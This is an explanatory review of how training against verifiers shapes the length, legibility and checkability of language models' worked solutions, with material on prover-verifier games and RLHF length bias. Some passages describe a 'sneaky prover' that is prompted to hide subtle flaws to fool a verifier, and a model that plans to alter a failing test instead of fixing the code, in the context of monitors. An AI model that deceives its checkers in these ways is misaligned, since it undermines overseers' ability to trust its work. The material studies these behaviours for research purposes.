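# Explanation length and readability in language models trained against a verifier

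## What is trained, what checks it, and what "readable" means

A language model usually writes out some steps before it answers a problem. When developers train it to solve problems better, a checker scores what it writes, and its writing shifts towards whatever scores well. This can make explanations longer or shorter, and easier or harder for a person to follow. The effect depends heavily on whether the checker scores the steps or only the final answer. In *Prover-Verifier Games Improve Legibility of LLM Outputs*, Kirchner, Chen and colleagues (2024) tested the effect of such training directly at OpenAI by training a large model to write solutions to school arithmetic problems that a much smaller model would judge correct.

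The prover is the model that writes solutions and learns from the verifier's verdicts on them. The verifier may be a program, another trained model or a person. The initial model is the prover before this training starts, when it has already learned to imitate text that people wrote.

### The text a model produces

Models read and write text in tokens, each of which may be a whole word, part of a word or a punctuation mark. Researchers usually measure the length of a solution in tokens. OpenAI's *Understanding and counting tokens* estimates that 100 tokens are about 75 English words on average, but the ratio varies with the language and with how the model splits text.

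A model writes one token at a time, and each choice depends on everything it has written so far. The steps in a solution therefore explain the answer to a reader and also serve as the model's working memory. *Chain of Thought Monitorability* (Korbak, Balesni and colleagues, 2025) explains why the model needs this memory on hard enough problems. A transformer, the design behind nearly all leading models, passes each token through a fixed stack of layers. When a problem takes a longer series of dependent steps than those layers can carry out, the model has to write intermediate results into the text and read them back.

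In the 2024 experiment, the model reasoned and presented its solution in the same text. Reasoning models, which developers have since built to think at length before answering, write two texts. The first is a reasoning trace, also called a chain of thought, which the model writes for itself. The second is a worked solution, the steps and answer it presents to a reader. The user may never see the trace, because many companies release only a summary of it. In *Chain-of-Thought Oversight Requires Separate Evidence for Faithfulness and Monitorability*, Li, Ma and colleagues (2026) warn against treating the trace, its summary and the final explanation as interchangeable. A summary can leave out the trace's hedging and backtracking, or make the reasoning look more coherent than it was. The final explanation may be written more to be clear or persuasive than to reflect the reasoning behind it.

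### How reward changes the writing

The training method throughout is reinforcement learning. OpenAI's *Vanilla Policy Gradient* describes the core idea as raising the probability of actions that lead to higher reward and lowering the probability of those that lead to lower reward. For a language model, the actions are tokens, and the reward is the score the verifier gives the finished text.

*DeepSeek-R1* (DeepSeek-AI, 2025), a report on a reasoning model from the Chinese company DeepSeek, describes a concrete version. The model writes 16 outputs for each question. The algorithm takes each output's reward, subtracts the group's average reward, and divides the result by the group's standard deviation. If 4 of the 16 outputs are right and earn 1, and the other 12 earn 0, the average is 0.25 and the standard deviation is about 0.43. Each right output then gets a value of about +1.73 and each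 wrong one about −0.58. The update makes the tokens of the right outputs more probable and those of the wrong outputs less probable. A small penalty keeps the model from moving too far at once from a reference copy of itself.

The update raises the probability of every token in a correct solution, including any pointless detour or false line that happened to do no harm. It doesn't distinguish the steps that led to the right answer from the others. Over thousands of questions, a habit that helps will spread because it appears more often among the correct outputs. Apart from the penalty, little discourages a habit that doesn't affect the reward.

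### Grading the answer or reading the steps

An answer grader is a verifier that compares the final answer with the known one and ignores everything before it. In the mathematics training behind *DeepSeek-R1*, the model had to put its result in a fixed format, such as inside a box, so that a simple rule could check it. For programming problems, the developers could run the code against a set of tests. They also rewarded the model for enclosing its reasoning between two markers. They placed no other constraint on the reasoning of the first model, DeepSeek-R1-Zero. When they trained DeepSeek-R1 itself, they added a reward based on the share of words in the reasoning that were in the target language. The textbook *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) calls answer comparison simple but brittle, because a model may solve a problem and still lose the reward by formatting the result in an unexpected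 way.

In an invented arithmetic problem, a hall has 23 rows of 17 seats, and 15 seats are out for repair. How many seats can people use? The four texts below all end in the right answer.

| | A reader can check it | A reader cannot check it |
|---|---|---|
| Short | 23 × 17 = 391, and 391 − 15 = 376. | Round up, take off the excess, then the repairs: 376. |
| Long | There are 23 rows with 17 seats each. Twenty rows hold 20 × 17 = 340 seats. The other three hold 3 × 17 = 51. Together that is 340 + 51 = 391. Of these, 15 are out for repair, and 391 − 15 = 376. So people can use 376 seats. | Call it 25 rows, so 425, or 20 to a row, so 460, no, too many. Back to the first, minus the two. Or start near 400. The 15 comes off at the end, or the start, same thing. 24 under 400, fits the first. Wait, the second as well. 376. |

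The two texts on the right don't help a reader check the answer. Someone who doubts it has to redo the calculation, and the longer text takes more time to read before that becomes clear. The longer text does contain some correct steps, such as subtracting two rows of 17 from 425 to get 391, which a patient reader could find. Length alone is therefore a poor guide to how easily a reader can check an explanation. Extra words help when they give a step that the reader would otherwise have to work out, but they get in the way when the reader has to figure out which of them matter.

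An answer grader gives all four texts the same reward. It would also give that reward to "23 × 17 = 381, and 381 − 5 = 376", where two mistakes cancel out. Korbak and colleagues write that under this kind of training, the only direct pressure on the reasoning is to help lead to a correct answer. The steps may still be readable, because the initial model learned to write from people and may go on writing much as they do. But if trying three methods in a muddle yields more right answers than one tidy derivation, training will favor the muddled text.

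When a verifier reads the steps, its judgment depends on the text, so training rewards the prover for writing steps that this particular verifier can follow, including steps the prover itself could have skipped. The verifier in the 2024 experiment was a small language model that scored how convincing a whole solution was. *VeriLogic* (2026) describes a reward for logic problems that depends partly on the final answer and partly on whether a submitted proof is valid. Other developers score each intermediate step separately, a method known as process reward or process supervision.

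However, a verifier that reads the steps can reward a false step if it is convincing. If the verifier is a small model that tends to score confident prose highly, training will push the prover towards confident prose. A useful definition of a checkable explanation has to account for false steps that the verifier rewards.

### Legibility and checkability

Legibility is how easily a given reader can follow a text and tell whether it is correct, so it depends on the reader. An adult can check the short solution on the left of the table at a glance, while a child who cannot yet multiply 23 by 17 needs the long one.

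Kirchner and colleagues measured legibility for people by showing them solutions and asking them to judge within 45 seconds whether each was correct. They recorded how often people judged correctly and how long they took. This measure depends on the time limit, since the same people would presumably catch more errors with an hour and scratch paper. The researchers describe it as only one of many ways to measure human legibility.

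Other measures carry the same name and test different things:

- Emmons, Zimmermann and colleagues (2025), in *A Pragmatic Way to Measure Chain-of-Thought Monitorability*, have a language model grade a trace from 0 to 4 on whether a person could follow it. A trace can earn the top mark while its reasoning is confused or goes down wrong paths. They grade separately for coverage, which asks whether the trace contains all the steps needed to reach the answer.
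- *Measuring Weak-to-Strong Legibility of Reasoning Models* (2026) counts length, repetition and backtracking against a trace, and then tests whether a weaker model can carry on from a partial copy of it.
- *On Language Drift during RLVR Post-Training* (2026) cuts a trace off before its answer and asks other models to predict where it is heading. A reader could pass this test on a clear but mistaken derivation, simply by predicting the mistaken answer.

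These choices affect any claim about length. Emmons and colleagues do not penalize wordy traces, but under a measure that includes length, a longer trace is less legible by definition.

Checkability, the formal counterpart of legibility, combines two properties that Kirchner and colleagues adapted from the theory of proof systems. For a solution z to problem x, c(x, z) is 1 if z ends in the known answer and 0 otherwise, and v(x, z) is the verifier's score, between 0 (reject) and 1 (accept).

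Completeness means that the verifier accepts correct solutions. The 2024 definition also requires the prover to be correct, so for every problem x, the prover's solution z satisfies c(x, z) = v(x, z) = 1. If the prover writes "23 × 17 = 391, and 391 − 15 = 376" and the verifier rejects it, completeness fails.

Soundness means that the verifier rejects every incorrect solution, including those written to fool it. Formally, for any prover of the same model family and any problem x, if the prover's solution z is incorrect (c(x, z) = 0), the verifier rejects it (v(x, z) = 0). For example, a sound verifier rejects "23 × 17 = 381, and 381 − 15 = 366" even if the surrounding prose is fluent.

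A verifier needs both properties to be useful. It could avoid rejecting correct solutions by accepting everything, or avoid accepting incorrect ones by rejecting everything. To train for both, the researchers prompted a single model to act as a helpful prover, rewarded for correct solutions that convinced the verifier, and as a sneaky prover, rewarded for incorrect solutions that did. They did not expect neural networks to be perfect, so they looked for a helpful prover that was usually right and a verifier that accepted most of its correct solutions and was rarely fooled by the attacks they tried.

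The sum with the cancelling mistakes shows a gap in the definition. Because c depends only on the final answer, "23 × 17 = 381, and 381 − 5 = 376" counts as correct, and a verifier that accepts it violates neither condition. The people in the timed test were held to a stricter standard, since they were told to judge the whole solution. Kirchner and colleagues concede that checkability may not capture everything one would want from legibility.

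Asking for checkable solutions may also cost accuracy. If a model trained only on answers solved 80 problems in 100, and one trained to be checkable as well solved 70, the difference of ten points would be the legibility tax. (The figures are invented.)

### Checking an answer is not seeing how the model found it

A reader who has verified that 391 − 15 = 376 knows that the answer is right, but not whether the model reached it by that calculation. The definitions of completeness and soundness don't cover how the model reached its answer.

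Faithfulness is how far a text reflects what actually produced the answer. Anthropic's *Tracing the thoughts of a large language model* (2025) gives an example from the company's model Claude. When Claude was asked how it added 36 and 59, its explanation described the school method of carrying the 1. The researchers traced Claude's internal activity and found two paths working in parallel, one estimating the sum and the other computing its last digit. The explanation is good for checking that the answer is 95, but it is wrong about how Claude computed it.

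The opposite mismatch is also possible. Yu, Tartaglini and colleagues (2026) point out in *Outcome Rewards Do Not Guarantee Verifiable or Causally Important Reasoning* that an answer may depend heavily on written steps that are too vague for an outsider to check. The muddled text in the table could be an example of this, useful to the model that wrote it but nearly useless to anyone else.

*Mitigating Legibility Tax with Decoupled Prover-Verifier Games* (2026) uses "faithful" in another sense. One model solves a problem, and a second model, the translator, rewrites the solution for a verifier. The paper calls the translator faithful when it keeps the solver's answer, which could more plainly be called answer agreement. If the solver gets 376 by rounding and the translator's text gets 376 by long multiplication, the answers agree, but the text doesn't show that the solver rounded.

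Monitorability is how well an observer can predict or detect properties of a model's behaviour from its reasoning trace and actions. Suppose a model asked to repair a program writes in its trace that it will alter the failing test instead. A monitor can flag this plan without determining whether every other line of the trace is faithful. Like legibility, monitorability depends on the reader, since the trace may contain the relevant sentence but the monitor may find it too hard to interpret. Li and colleagues count a behaviour as monitorable for a class of monitors only when a monitor in that class beats a simple baseline on held-out test cases.

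## Before 2024: why a model's first solutions are short

OpenAI announced its experiment in *Prover-Verifier Games improve legibility of language model outputs* (2024), which includes several solutions to one problem, starting with the initial model's. The problem asks how old Shawna's father is if Aliya is 3, Shawna is three times as old as Aliya, and the father is five times as old as Shawna. The initial model's solution has two sentences and about 20 words. It begins, "It follows that Shawna is currently 3² = 9 years old." The other sentence multiplies 9 by 5 to get 45, which is correct.

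The solution never mentions Aliya, her age, or the relation "three times as old" that connects her age to Shawna's, so the words "It follows that" refer back to nothing. The solution also gives no reason for writing 3². One 3 is Aliya's age and the other is the multiplier, and they happen to be equal in this problem. If Aliya were 4, Shawna would be 3 × 4 = 12, and squaring either 3 or 4 would give the wrong age. A model that had mistakenly squared Aliya's age would have written the same line, so a reader can't tell from it whether the model understood the problem.

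To check the solution, a reader has to work out where each 3 comes from, which is most of the work of solving the problem. Readers can manage this when problems are this easy, and people in the timed test could judge the initial model's solutions fairly reliably, though the versions written after training supply the missing steps. OpenAI chose this example for display, so its length may not be typical.

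### Where the style may come from

Kirchner and colleagues didn't test why the first solutions are short. The likely causes below are inferences from how they prepared and prompted the model.

Kirchner and colleagues had lightly tuned the prover on a variety of mathematical text, including proofs and derivations by people. The text included some of the training problems from GSM8K, the collection of school arithmetic problems on which they ran the experiment. In this kind of tuning, the model sees a problem x followed by a human solution y made up of n tokens, and training raises the probability that the model assigns to the solution:

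p(y | x) = p(y₁ | x) × p(y₂ | x, y₁) × … × p(yₙ | x, y₁, …, yₙ₋₁)

Each factor is the probability of the next token, given the problem and the solution so far. The last token marks the end of the text, so the model also learns where human writers tend to stop. The formula does not measure whether a reader could follow the solution. If the writers regularly skip a step, the model becomes more likely to skip it too.

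People who write derivations skip steps because they rely on the reader to fill the gaps. For *Training Verifiers to Solve Math Word Problems*, Cobbe, Kosaraju and colleagues (2021) hired people to write GSM8K, a set of 8,500 problems that each take two to eight steps, with solutions in ordinary language. They told the writers to explain as much as possible in their own style, but some solutions still skip steps.

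Some of the solutions are thorough. In a problem about sodas at a party, the solution works out how many sodas there are, how many people make up half the guests, and how many sodas those guests drink, and it names each quantity. Others are closer to the Shawna solution. In one problem, Jeff and Brad divide 100 dollars, and Jeff gets four times as much as Brad. The human solution starts by dividing 100 by 5, leaving the reader to work out that the 5 is Brad's one share plus Jeff's four.

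Cobbe and colleagues had other workers solve the problems again, and repaired or discarded any problem on which the final answers disagreed. This check, much like the one an answer grader applies to a model, would catch a wrong answer but not a missing explanation.

Solutions to competition mathematics problems leave even more to the reader. *Measuring Mathematical Problem Solving With the MATH Dataset* (Hendrycks, Burns and colleagues, 2021) presents 12,500 problems from high school contests, each with a step-by-step solution. In one problem, Tom has a red, a green, a blue and three identical yellow marbles, and the question is how many different pairs he can choose. The solution adds one pair of yellow marbles to "4 choose 2" = 6 pairs of different colors, for a total of 7. It leaves out that the 4 is the number of colors and how to calculate "4 choose 2", neither of which an experienced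 contestant would need to be told. Kirchner and colleagues name only GSM8K among the tuning data, so MATH is evidence of how people write such solutions but may not have influenced this model.

The Shawna solution, at about 130 characters, is short even by these standards. *From Calculation to Adjudication* (2024) reports that human solutions to 1,319 GSM8K problems average 293 characters, or roughly 50 to 60 words. For the two hardest levels of MATH, the average is 644 characters. However, the Shawna problem needs only two multiplications, which puts it at the easy end of GSM8K. The solution has one sentence for each, as the Jeff and Brad solution does for its two calculations.

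A model's use of written steps as working memory may also have shaped its solutions. When Cobbe and colleagues trained a 6-billion-parameter model to give the final answer directly, it solved 5.2% of problems, compared with 20.6% when it wrote out a solution first. The benefit depends on getting the steps right. Hendrycks and colleagues found that a smaller model's accuracy on MATH fell from 6.9% to 5.3% when it wrote a solution before its answer, and they suspect that early mistakes caused the rest of the solution to go wrong.

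In the Shawna solution, the model needs the intermediate result 9 to reach 45. It can read Aliya's age in the problem, so repeating it would do little for the calculation. Repeating it would help a reader, but nothing had yet rewarded the model for being easy to follow.

The prompt doesn't obviously explain why the first solutions are short. Kirchner and colleagues sampled the initial model's solutions with a prompt that asked it to "show all your work" and included two worked examples of five or six steps each. If the Shawna solution came from this prompt, as the paper implies, the model wrote two bare sentences despite being asked for more. The trained provers received a different prompt, which asked for a detailed solution that explained every step, so some of the difference between the first solutions and the later ones may come from the prompt. A cleaner test would tune one copy of a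 model on terse solutions and another on full ones, then give both the same prompt.

### How much a reader needs

How much a solution can leave out depends on who is reading it. Suppose someone claims that 8051 is composite, meaning it is the product of two smaller whole numbers. The equation 8051 = 83 × 97 proves this to anyone who can multiply. The search for this proof can be much longer than the proof itself. Someone who divided 8051 by each prime in turn, starting from 2, would fail 22 times before reaching 83, but the reader doesn't need to see those failures.

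A reader who can't reliably multiply two-digit numbers needs the partial products:

- 83 × 90 = 7470
- 83 × 7 = 581
- 7470 + 581 = 8051

For a still weaker reader, the proof could split 83 × 7 into 80 × 7 = 560 and 3 × 7 = 21, and do the same for 83 × 90. Each expansion makes the steps easier and the text longer. Another proof, 8051 = 90² − 7² = (90 − 7) × (90 + 7), is short and easier to do in one's head, but it convinces only someone who knows the rule for a difference of two squares.

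One problem in the paper by Hendrycks and colleagues shows the same trade-off in a model's writing. The task is to count the three-digit numbers of the form "ab5" that are divisible by 3. The human solution lists the possible sums of the digits a and b, counts the pairs that give each sum, and adds the counts to get 30. The model's solution is shorter. It uses the fact that the two-digit number "ab" must leave a remainder of 1 when divided by 3, and that 30 of the 90 two-digit numbers do. Hendrycks and colleagues call this explanation correct and simple, but the reader has to see why a number leaves the same remainder as the sum of its digits, and why exactly a third of the 90 numbers qualify. Someone who finds either point difficult may prefer the longer solution.

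A small verifier model may be in the position of the weaker reader. If it can't reliably multiply 83 by 97, it has no good way to tell "83 × 97 = 8051" from "83 × 97 = 8151". If the solution shows the partial products, the verifier only has to judge easier steps.

Longer text normally takes longer to check, because an error could be in any line. But a theorem from the early 1990s, about probabilistically checkable proofs, shows that any formal proof can be rewritten in a longer form that a computer can check by reading a small, fixed number of randomly chosen places, however long the proof is. A correct proof in this form always passes, while anything offered as a proof of a false claim fails with, for example, 99% probability. This works because the rewriting spreads the effects of any error across the whole text. In an ordinary proof with one bad line in a thousand, reading three random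 lines would find the bad one only 0.3% of the time. But if at least half of all possible spot checks would expose a false claim, seven independent checks will miss it less than 1% of the time, since (1/2)⁷ = 1/128. The extra length makes the proof easier for a machine to check, but a person would learn nothing from reading it. A language model's solution doesn't have this structure, so someone who reads only a few lines of it can easily miss a mistake.

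### Models tuned for chat often start out wordy

Chat-tuned models usually write much more than the initial model of the 2024 experiment. In *One Bias After Another* (2026), Fein, Lamparth and colleagues had one such model, Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, solve GSM8K problems. Its correct solutions averaged 171 words and its incorrect ones 184, about three times the length of the human solutions. Fein and colleagues used the model's correct solutions as their *concise* examples.

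Much of this wordiness probably comes from reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). People compare pairs of answers and mark the one they prefer. Developers train a second model, the reward model, to give the preferred answer a higher score, and then train the language model to write answers that score well. In the standard form of the method, if two answers have scores R₁ and R₂, the predicted probability that a person prefers the first is

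1 / (1 + e^(−(R₁ − R₂))).

If one answer scores a point higher than another, the predicted probability that a person prefers it is therefore about 73%. The reward model is a verifier that takes the whole text as input, but it predicts what people will like, which can differ from what is correct. If people tend to choose longer answers, it will tend to give longer answers higher scores.

In *A Long Way to Go* (2023), Singhal, Xu and colleagues measured how much of the improvement from RLHF came from longer answers. They trained models with 7 billion parameters on three kinds of data: general questions with human ratings (WebGPT), technical questions ranked by votes on StackExchange, and assistant conversations with automatically generated preferences (RLCD). They grouped the answers by length into bands 20 tokens wide and compared the rewards within each band before and after training. Any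 gain within a band couldn't be due to a shift towards longer answers.

They also replaced the learned reward with a formula that looked only at length:

reward = 1 − |length / target − 1|

This reward depends only on the answer's length and is highest when that length exactly matches the target. The win rates below are the share of comparisons in which OpenAI models simulating human raters preferred the trained model's answer to the original model's.

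| | WebGPT | StackExchange | RLCD |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average tokens before RLHF | 100 | 203 | 59 |
| Average tokens after RLHF | 230 | 257 | 94 |
| Share of reward gain not due to length | 2% | 53% | 27% |
| Win rate with the learned reward | 58% | 58% | 63% |
| Win rate with the length-only reward | 56% | 59% | 64% |

On WebGPT, the model earned almost all of its extra reward by writing longer answers. The StackExchange figure may understate the role of length, since the original answers were close to the length limit. Singhal and colleagues also warn that the simulated raters may themselves favor long answers.

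Even so, training on the length-only reward worked better on WebGPT than simply choosing long answers. The trained model's answers averaged 118 tokens and won 56% of comparisons, while the longest of eight answers from the original model averaged 141 tokens but won only 48%. The researchers suggest that the penalty for moving too far from the original model discouraged repetition, so the model had to reach the target length by writing more descriptive text.

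Other work from the same period found the preference for longer answers in both reward models and human ratings. *Loose lips sink ships* (2023) plotted the scores of 4,000 answers against their lengths and found that a reward model trained on human preferences tended to score longer answers higher. *Explaining Length Bias in LLM-Based Preference Evaluations* (2024) reports that the answers human raters chose were generally longer than those they rejected. It attributes this to raters liking detail and cautions that length itself is only a superficial part of how people judge quality.

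It is therefore hard to say how much of the preference is a mistake. *Bias Fitting to Mitigate Length Bias of Reward Model in RLHF* (2025) leaves open whether human preferences are independent of length, because people often rate a thorough explanation above a brief, vague one. In the 8051 example, a rater who needed the partial products would be right to prefer the longer proof. The preference becomes a problem when a reward model gives padding the same credit as useful explanation.

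The evidence from 2025 and 2026 is mixed. In *PIKA* (2025), the reward model chose the longest of five candidate answers for 30.8% of 5,000 prompts, compared with the 20% expected by chance. The chosen answers were only 7.5% longer on average than the rejected ones, which suggests a fairly mild preference for longer answers.

Some newer reward models even prefer shorter solutions. Fein and colleagues measured how often five reward models preferred a correct GSM8K solution to an incorrect one, then repeated the test with the correct solutions expanded to an average of 477 words. The extra words shouldn't have changed the result, since the solutions were still correct. An older model chose the correct solution much more often when it was wordy, but several newer ones chose it less often, and so sometimes preferred a shorter wrong answer. The developers of the newer models had selected the training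 data to remove the preference for length, and Fein and colleagues think this may have gone too far.

Removing the preference for length can also hurt answers that need to be long. *Reward Bias Substitution* (2026) cites a study in which Bu and colleagues tested two ways to make reward models less sensitive to length. Both made the models worse at predicting human preferences overall. On prompts where people wanted the longer answer, the failure rate more than doubled. The review also describes a source of length that doesn't depend on raters' tastes. Some developers score answers against a checklist. In one such system, 90.2% of the weight was on items that required the answer to contain something, and longer answers tended to satisfy more of those items.

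Chat models still vary widely in how much they write. Borisov, Gröger and colleagues (2026), in *Do Chatbot LLMs Talk Too Much?*, gave 76 of them 304 prompts that needed only a very short reply, such as a capital city or a one-line command. The typical number of characters beyond the shortest sufficient answer varied about tenfold between models. They also describe earlier work by Chiang and Lee, who gave models arithmetic questions with the answer already stated in the text. Models trained with RLHF still wrote out long calculations, and sometimes made mistakes in them that a direct answer would have avoided.

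The length of a prover's first solutions therefore depends on its earlier training, which can also affect whether a verifier makes them longer or shorter. The lightly tuned model of 2024 initially left out steps that it could add, whereas a model that started out wordy in a 2026 experiment came to write shorter solutions.

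## 2021 to 2024: training a large model to convince a smaller one

Kirchner and colleagues wanted the prover's reward to depend on the steps it wrote out, so they chose a verifier they assumed was too weak to solve the problems by itself and would have to rely on those steps.

Since the 1980s, well before large language models, computer scientists have studied how a weak but trustworthy verifier can check the claims of a powerful prover that may be lying.

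### Proofs for a checker that can ask questions

*The Knowledge Complexity of Interactive Proof-Systems* (Goldwasser, Micali and Rackoff, 1985) described proofs in which the recipient has to ask questions and accepts a small risk of error. A familiar illustration uses a color-blind verifier and two balls that are identical except, the prover claims, in color. The verifier hides the balls, flips a coin to decide whether to swap them, shows them again and asks whether they have moved. The prover always answers correctly if the colors differ and can only guess if they don't. Twenty correct answers in a row convince the verifier, because the chance of guessing them all is about one in a million.

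Later work showed that, by asking questions, a fast verifier can check the answer to any yes-or-no problem that a computer can solve with a moderate amount of memory, including many that nobody knows how to solve quickly.

The experiments with neural networks mostly dropped the verifier's questions. The prover sends a single message and the verifier judges it, as with an ordinary written proof. Because the verifier can't ask about a missing step, the prover has to include every step the verifier needs.

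### Why the verifier has to commit first

In *Learning to Give Checkable Answers with Prover-Verifier Games*, Anil, Zhang and colleagues (2021) replaced both the prover and the verifier with neural networks, which learned through training what form a proof should take. On problems with yes-or-no answers, training rewards the verifier for answering correctly and the prover whenever the verifier answers yes, even when the correct answer is no.

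Suppose the verifier reads the prover's message and assigns "yes" a probability of p. The prover's loss is always −log p. The verifier's loss is −log p if the right answer is yes and −log(1 − p) if it is no. With p = 0.9 and a right answer of yes, both losses are about 0.11. If the right answer is no, the prover's loss is still 0.11, but the verifier's is 2.30. The two networks therefore benefit from cooperating when the right answer is yes and work against each other when it is no.

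The outcome depends on which network settles on its strategy first. A strategy here is a complete set of trained weights, which determines how the network responds to any problem.

If the prover goes first, the verifier can adapt to whatever the prover sends, so informative messages raise the prover's loss. Suppose half the claims are true. When the messages carry no information, the verifier can do no better than p = 0.5, and the prover's average loss is 0.69. When the messages let the verifier reach p = 0.9 on true claims and p = 0.1 on false ones, the prover's average loss rises to 1.20. The prover therefore does best by sending noise. Anil and colleagues call this failure "flood-the-zone", after the propaganda tactic of burying the truth under worthless information.

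A different failure occurs if the verifier is given the problem before it chooses a strategy. It can then choose "always say yes" or "always say no", whichever is right for that problem, and ignore the message.

Both failures disappear when the verifier commits to a rule before the problem arrives. The prover then looks for the message that does best against that rule. A verifier that accepts anything written in a confident tone will lose, because the prover can write confidently about false claims too. The best rule accepts only messages that the prover cannot produce when the claim is false. Anil and colleagues proved that when the verifier leads and the prover follows, the stable outcomes, called Stackelberg equilibria, are exactly those in which the verifier's rule is complete and sound, provided that the verifier can choose such a rule.

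If both networks choose at the same time, a complete and sound rule is still stable, but so are some useless arrangements. For example, the verifier might ignore every message while the prover sends noise, and neither would gain by changing only its own behavior.

In one test of the idea, the networks looked at images of 10 by 10 red and blue squares. Each image contained a small plus sign, and the verifier had to judge the claim that the plus was a particular color. It could examine only part of the image, so it needed the prover to tell it where to look. The prover learned to send the location of the plus. When the claim was false, it sent the location of the patch of the claimed color that looked most like a plus, and the verifier looked there and rejected the claim.

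High accuracy in such a game could be misleading, because a verifier may learn to recognize some quirk in the prover's messages that accompanies false claims. Anil and colleagues call this the prover's "tell". To rule it out, they froze the verifier and continued to train the prover against it, and then optimized the messages directly. The verifier resisted these attacks almost perfectly. A verifier trained with a prover that always argued for the true answer also accepted every true claim, but it had no resistance to false ones under the same attacks, because its training had never required any.

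### A verifier written by hand

Amit, Goldwasser and colleagues (2024), in *Models That Prove Their Own Correctness*, avoided the problem of a gullible verifier by writing it themselves and training only the prover. Their task was to find the greatest common divisor of two numbers and prove that it is right. For 48 and 18 the answer is 6, and the proof is the pair of numbers −1 and 3, because

48 × (−1) + 18 × 3 = 6.

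A short program can check that 6 divides both 48 and 18 and that the equation holds. Any common divisor of 48 and 18 must also divide the left-hand side, which equals 6, so no common divisor can be larger than 6. If a prover claimed the answer was 3, no pair of whole numbers would satisfy the equation, because every combination of 48 and 18 is a multiple of 6. The program is sound against every prover, including one that has read its code.

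Amit and colleagues trained a small model with 6.3 million parameters on answers alone, and it gave the right divisor 99.8% of the time. After training on examples that included proofs, it was still right 98.8% of the time but could prove only 60.3% of its answers. Adding reinforcement learning on the verifier's verdict raised the share it could prove to 78.3%.

The most effective method was to train the model on examples that included intermediate steps of the calculation that produces the proof. The model then proved 96.0% of its answers. A simple filter removed those steps, so the verifier received only the finished proof. The model needed a long working text to produce a proof consisting of two numbers, much as a reasoning model may need a long trace to write a short worked solution.

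*Neural Interactive Proofs* (2024) distinguishes work that depends on hand-crafted proof systems from work in which the verifier learns. A hand-written verifier is only possible where someone knows how to write one, and no such program exists for checking a solution, in ordinary English, to a word problem about ages or marbles. A learned verifier can read the solution, but its verdict is not guaranteed to be correct. *Human-LLM Deliberation as Interactive Proof* (2026) makes a similar point about people, who may make mistakes when reviewing a model's answer, whereas the classical theory assumes a verifier that carries out every check exactly.

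### The 2024 training loop

Kirchner and colleagues used models from the GPT-4 family for both the prover and the verifier. In the main run, the verifier had about a thousandth of the prover's pretraining compute. Much smaller verifiers and verifiers as large as the prover both worked badly. The researchers added 100,000 problems to GSM8K, which they generated and validated with ChatGPT. They then split the problems randomly in half, training the prover on one half and the verifier on the other. If both had trained on the same problems, the verifier could have memorized the answers and scored the prover's solutions without evaluating the steps.

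Training runs in rounds, and each round has the same sequence:

1. The researchers collect solutions to the verifier's problems. In round 0, these all come from the initial model. In later rounds, provers from the earlier rounds supply a share of them. The solutions from each source are half correct and half incorrect.
2. They train a verifier on these solutions, starting from the same untrained copy each time.
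3. They freeze the verifier and train the prover against it, starting again from the initial model. For each problem, a random draw assigns the prover the helpful or the sneaky role.
4. In the main run, they stop the round when the sneaky prover's incorrect solutions score as high as the helpful prover's correct ones. The new provers then supply solutions for the next round.

Neither model carries its weights over from one round to the next, and the amount of verifier training and the number of solutions per problem stay constant. So if the helpful prover writes better solutions in round 4 than in round 1, it is because its verifier was trained on a different mixture of solutions.

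In the sneaky role, the model is prompted to write a detailed explanation like the helpful prover's, but with a subtle flaw that changes the answer. The prompt includes an instruction not to point out the flaw and a warning that the model will receive negative feedback if the flaw is too obvious.

The verifier reads a problem x and a solution z and gives the solution a score V(x, z), which can be any positive or negative number. It learns from pairs of solutions to the same problem. If z₁ is correct and z₂ is not, the loss for the pair is

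−log σ(V(x, z₁) − V(x, z₂)), where σ(t) = 1 / (1 + e^(−t)).

This is the same comparison formula that RLHF uses for human preferences, with correctness in place of preference. If the correct solution scores 2 and the incorrect one scores 1, the loss is 0.31. If the scores are the other way round, it is 1.31. A pair in which both solutions are correct, or both incorrect, gives the verifier nothing to learn about their order. (The paper prints this term without the minus sign, which would reward the verifier for ranking solutions the wrong way round, but the accompanying text makes the intention clear.)

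The full loss adds λ × V(x, z)², where λ is a small constant. Without this term, the verifier could add 100 to every score for a problem without changing the comparisons. The term keeps the scores centered near zero.

The training labels depend only on the final answer, and nobody marks which steps are valid. The verifier has to find features of the text that separate correct solutions from incorrect ones, and the researchers hoped that checking the steps would be the best way to do this. They chose comparisons over scoring each solution separately for engineering convenience, and found in preliminary experiments that the choice made little difference to training.

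### What the theorem guarantees

Kirchner and colleagues trained the verifier before the prover, the order that Anil and colleagues had found to work. Kirchner and colleagues also proved a similar theorem for their own version of the game, in which the prover submits whole solutions instead of messages about a yes-or-no question.

In this idealized game, the verifier's score v lies between 0 and 1. Let q be 1 if a solution fits its role, meaning that it is correct and comes from the helpful prover or is incorrect and comes from the sneaky prover. Otherwise q is 0. The prover's reward r(v, q) must satisfy two conditions:

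- r(v₁, 1) > r(v₂, 0) for any scores v₁ and v₂. A solution that fits its role always earns more than one that doesn't.
- r(v₁, 1) > r(v₂, 1) whenever v₁ > v₂. Among solutions that fit their role, the more convincing one earns more.

The verifier's loss is zero only if it gives 1 to every correct solution that the provers submit and 0 to every incorrect one. A verifier and a helpful prover are complete and sound if and only if they belong to a Stackelberg equilibrium in which the verifier leads (Theorem 1).

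One direction of the proof starts with a complete and sound pair. The helpful prover's solutions are all correct and score 1, so it can't do better. The sneaky prover's incorrect solutions all score 0, and by the first condition, submitting a correct one would earn it even less. The verifier makes no mistakes. No player can gain by changing strategy, so this is an equilibrium.

For the other direction, each of three possible faults would contradict the assumption of an equilibrium. If the helpful prover gets a problem wrong, it could get a higher reward by submitting any correct solution. If the verifier gives a correct solution less than full marks, its loss is above zero, so its strategy isn't optimal. If any incorrect solution would score above zero, the sneaky prover could get a higher reward by submitting it.

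The second half of the proof assumes that the verifier can reduce its loss to zero. This requires at least one of the available verifiers to be complete and sound, which Anil and colleagues state as an assumption. That assumption may fail for a small language model that can't multiply reliably.

The theorem also allows the prover to be any fixed rule that assigns a solution to each problem. Real language models choose their words partly at random and can represent only some of these rules. Kirchner and colleagues acknowledge this gap and add that training neural networks is not guaranteed to find an equilibrium efficiently. *Mitigating Legibility Tax with Decoupled Prover-Verifier Games*, which uses a separate translator model, objects to the definition because a model can get some problems wrong and still give checkable proofs for the others.

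Even if every assumption held, the theorem would not guarantee text that people can read. A prover and verifier could reach an equilibrium using a code that people can't read, as long as the code convinced the verifier only of correct answers. The prover's starting point and the penalty for moving away from it make this less likely in practice, but the experiment still had to test whether people could follow the text.

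### How the reward treats four solutions

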